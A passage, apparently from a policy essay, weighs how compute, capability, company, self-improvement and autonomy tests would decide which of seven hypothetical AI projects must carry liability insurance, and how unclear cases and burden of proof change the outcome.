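| Frontier training run | Caught | Unclear | Caught | Missed | Caught |
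| Internal automated researcher | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Self-improvement startup | Missed | Unclear | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Distilled model | Missed | Unclear | Unclear | Missed | Missed |
| Hobbyist's agent | Unclear | Unclear | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Academic paper | Missed | Missed | Unclear | Caught | Missed |
| Tuning tool | Missed | Missed | Missed | Unclear | Missed |

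For the last two projects, "missed" is the right answer. The academic experiment is isolated and weak, and the tuning tool is ordinary software.

Nobody can test the frontier model's capability until the laboratory has trained it. The startup's system may be testable already, but the company has a financial reason to produce a low score. Anthropic supported SB 53's exemptions for startups and smaller companies because such companies are less likely to develop powerful models. That assumption is fair for most startups but not for this one. The company test covers this startup only because the test counts spending. If the startup cut its spending from $100 million to $80 million a month, it would spend $960 million a year and no longer be covered.

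The distilled model would probably fail a test of AI research ability but might pass one of hacking ability, so the result depends on which dangers lawmakers choose to measure. The result of the self-improvement test is unclear, because an AI system did help to train the distilled model, but that model may not count as advanced. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act might not help either. It can extend to later models trained largely on the original's outputs, but it binds only the original developer, related companies, their successors and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so it might not cover an independent distiller.

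The hobbyist's result on the compute test depends on whether the law applies the test to the model or to the person who modified it. The capability result is uncertain because the publisher may have tested the model without the tools the hobbyist added. Sexton expects laws about models to miss agent systems for a similar reason.

The academic system does improve itself, but it changes the software around a small model and does not develop an advanced model. A law that used the word "self-improving" without defining it would probably cover this system. The tuning tool changes settings all night without approval, so the autonomy test would cover it if a court decided it counted as AI.

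### Deciding the unclear cases

Eight of the 35 entries are unclear: two each for the distilled model and the hobbyist's agent, and one each for the frontier training run, the startup, the academic paper and the tuning tool. How a regulator treats unclear entries therefore matters as much as how it combines the tests.

The table below shows which projects would need insurance if unclear cases were exempt, and which would need it if the developer had to prove that the project was exempt.

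| Rule | Doubtful cases exempt | Doubtful cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| All five tests | None | None |
| Any one test | All except the distilled model and the tuning tool | All seven |
| At least two tests | Frontier run, internal researcher, startup | All except the tuning tool |
| Company and self-improvement | Frontier run, internal researcher, startup | The same three |
| Capability and autonomy | Internal researcher | Internal researcher, startup, hobbyist |
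| Capability alone | Internal researcher | All except the academic paper and the tuning tool |

Combining the company and self-improvement tests covers the three projects closest to Hanson's scenario, and this result is the most stable because it does not depend on any doubtful entry. Adding the capability and autonomy tests as an alternative would also cover the hobbyist and still exempt the academics, provided that projects with doubtful results had to insure.

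The capability test alone sorts all seven projects sensibly if developers bear the burden of proof. But the seven include only one distilled model and one hobbyist, while Llama alone had more than 80,000 modified versions by the end of 2024. Proving each harmless would cost $8 billion at $100,000 per assessment, or $80 million with a $1,000 automated test. Requiring this proof would let lawmakers catch more small dangerous projects, but it would also impose costs on many small harmless ones, though a cheaper test would lower those costs.

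They can also trade accuracy for speed. An official who can act in a day will make more mistakes than a court that takes months, but the court leaves dangerous work uninsured for longer. Testing early is less accurate too, because a forecast made before training is less reliable than a test of the finished model.

Other errors remain however lawmakers combine the tests. A rule can cover the hobbyist even if nobody knows the hobbyist exists. If the combined tests cover 99% of dangerous small projects but only 20% of those projects' owners come forward or get caught, about 20% of the projects will be insured. Adding another test could raise that share by at most 0.2 percentage points.

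Projects also change after someone has checked them. A customer could connect the distilled chatbot to a company's network, and a stranger could apply the method in the academic paper to a much stronger model. Even then, the university's experiment would still be harmless, and exempting it would have been correct.
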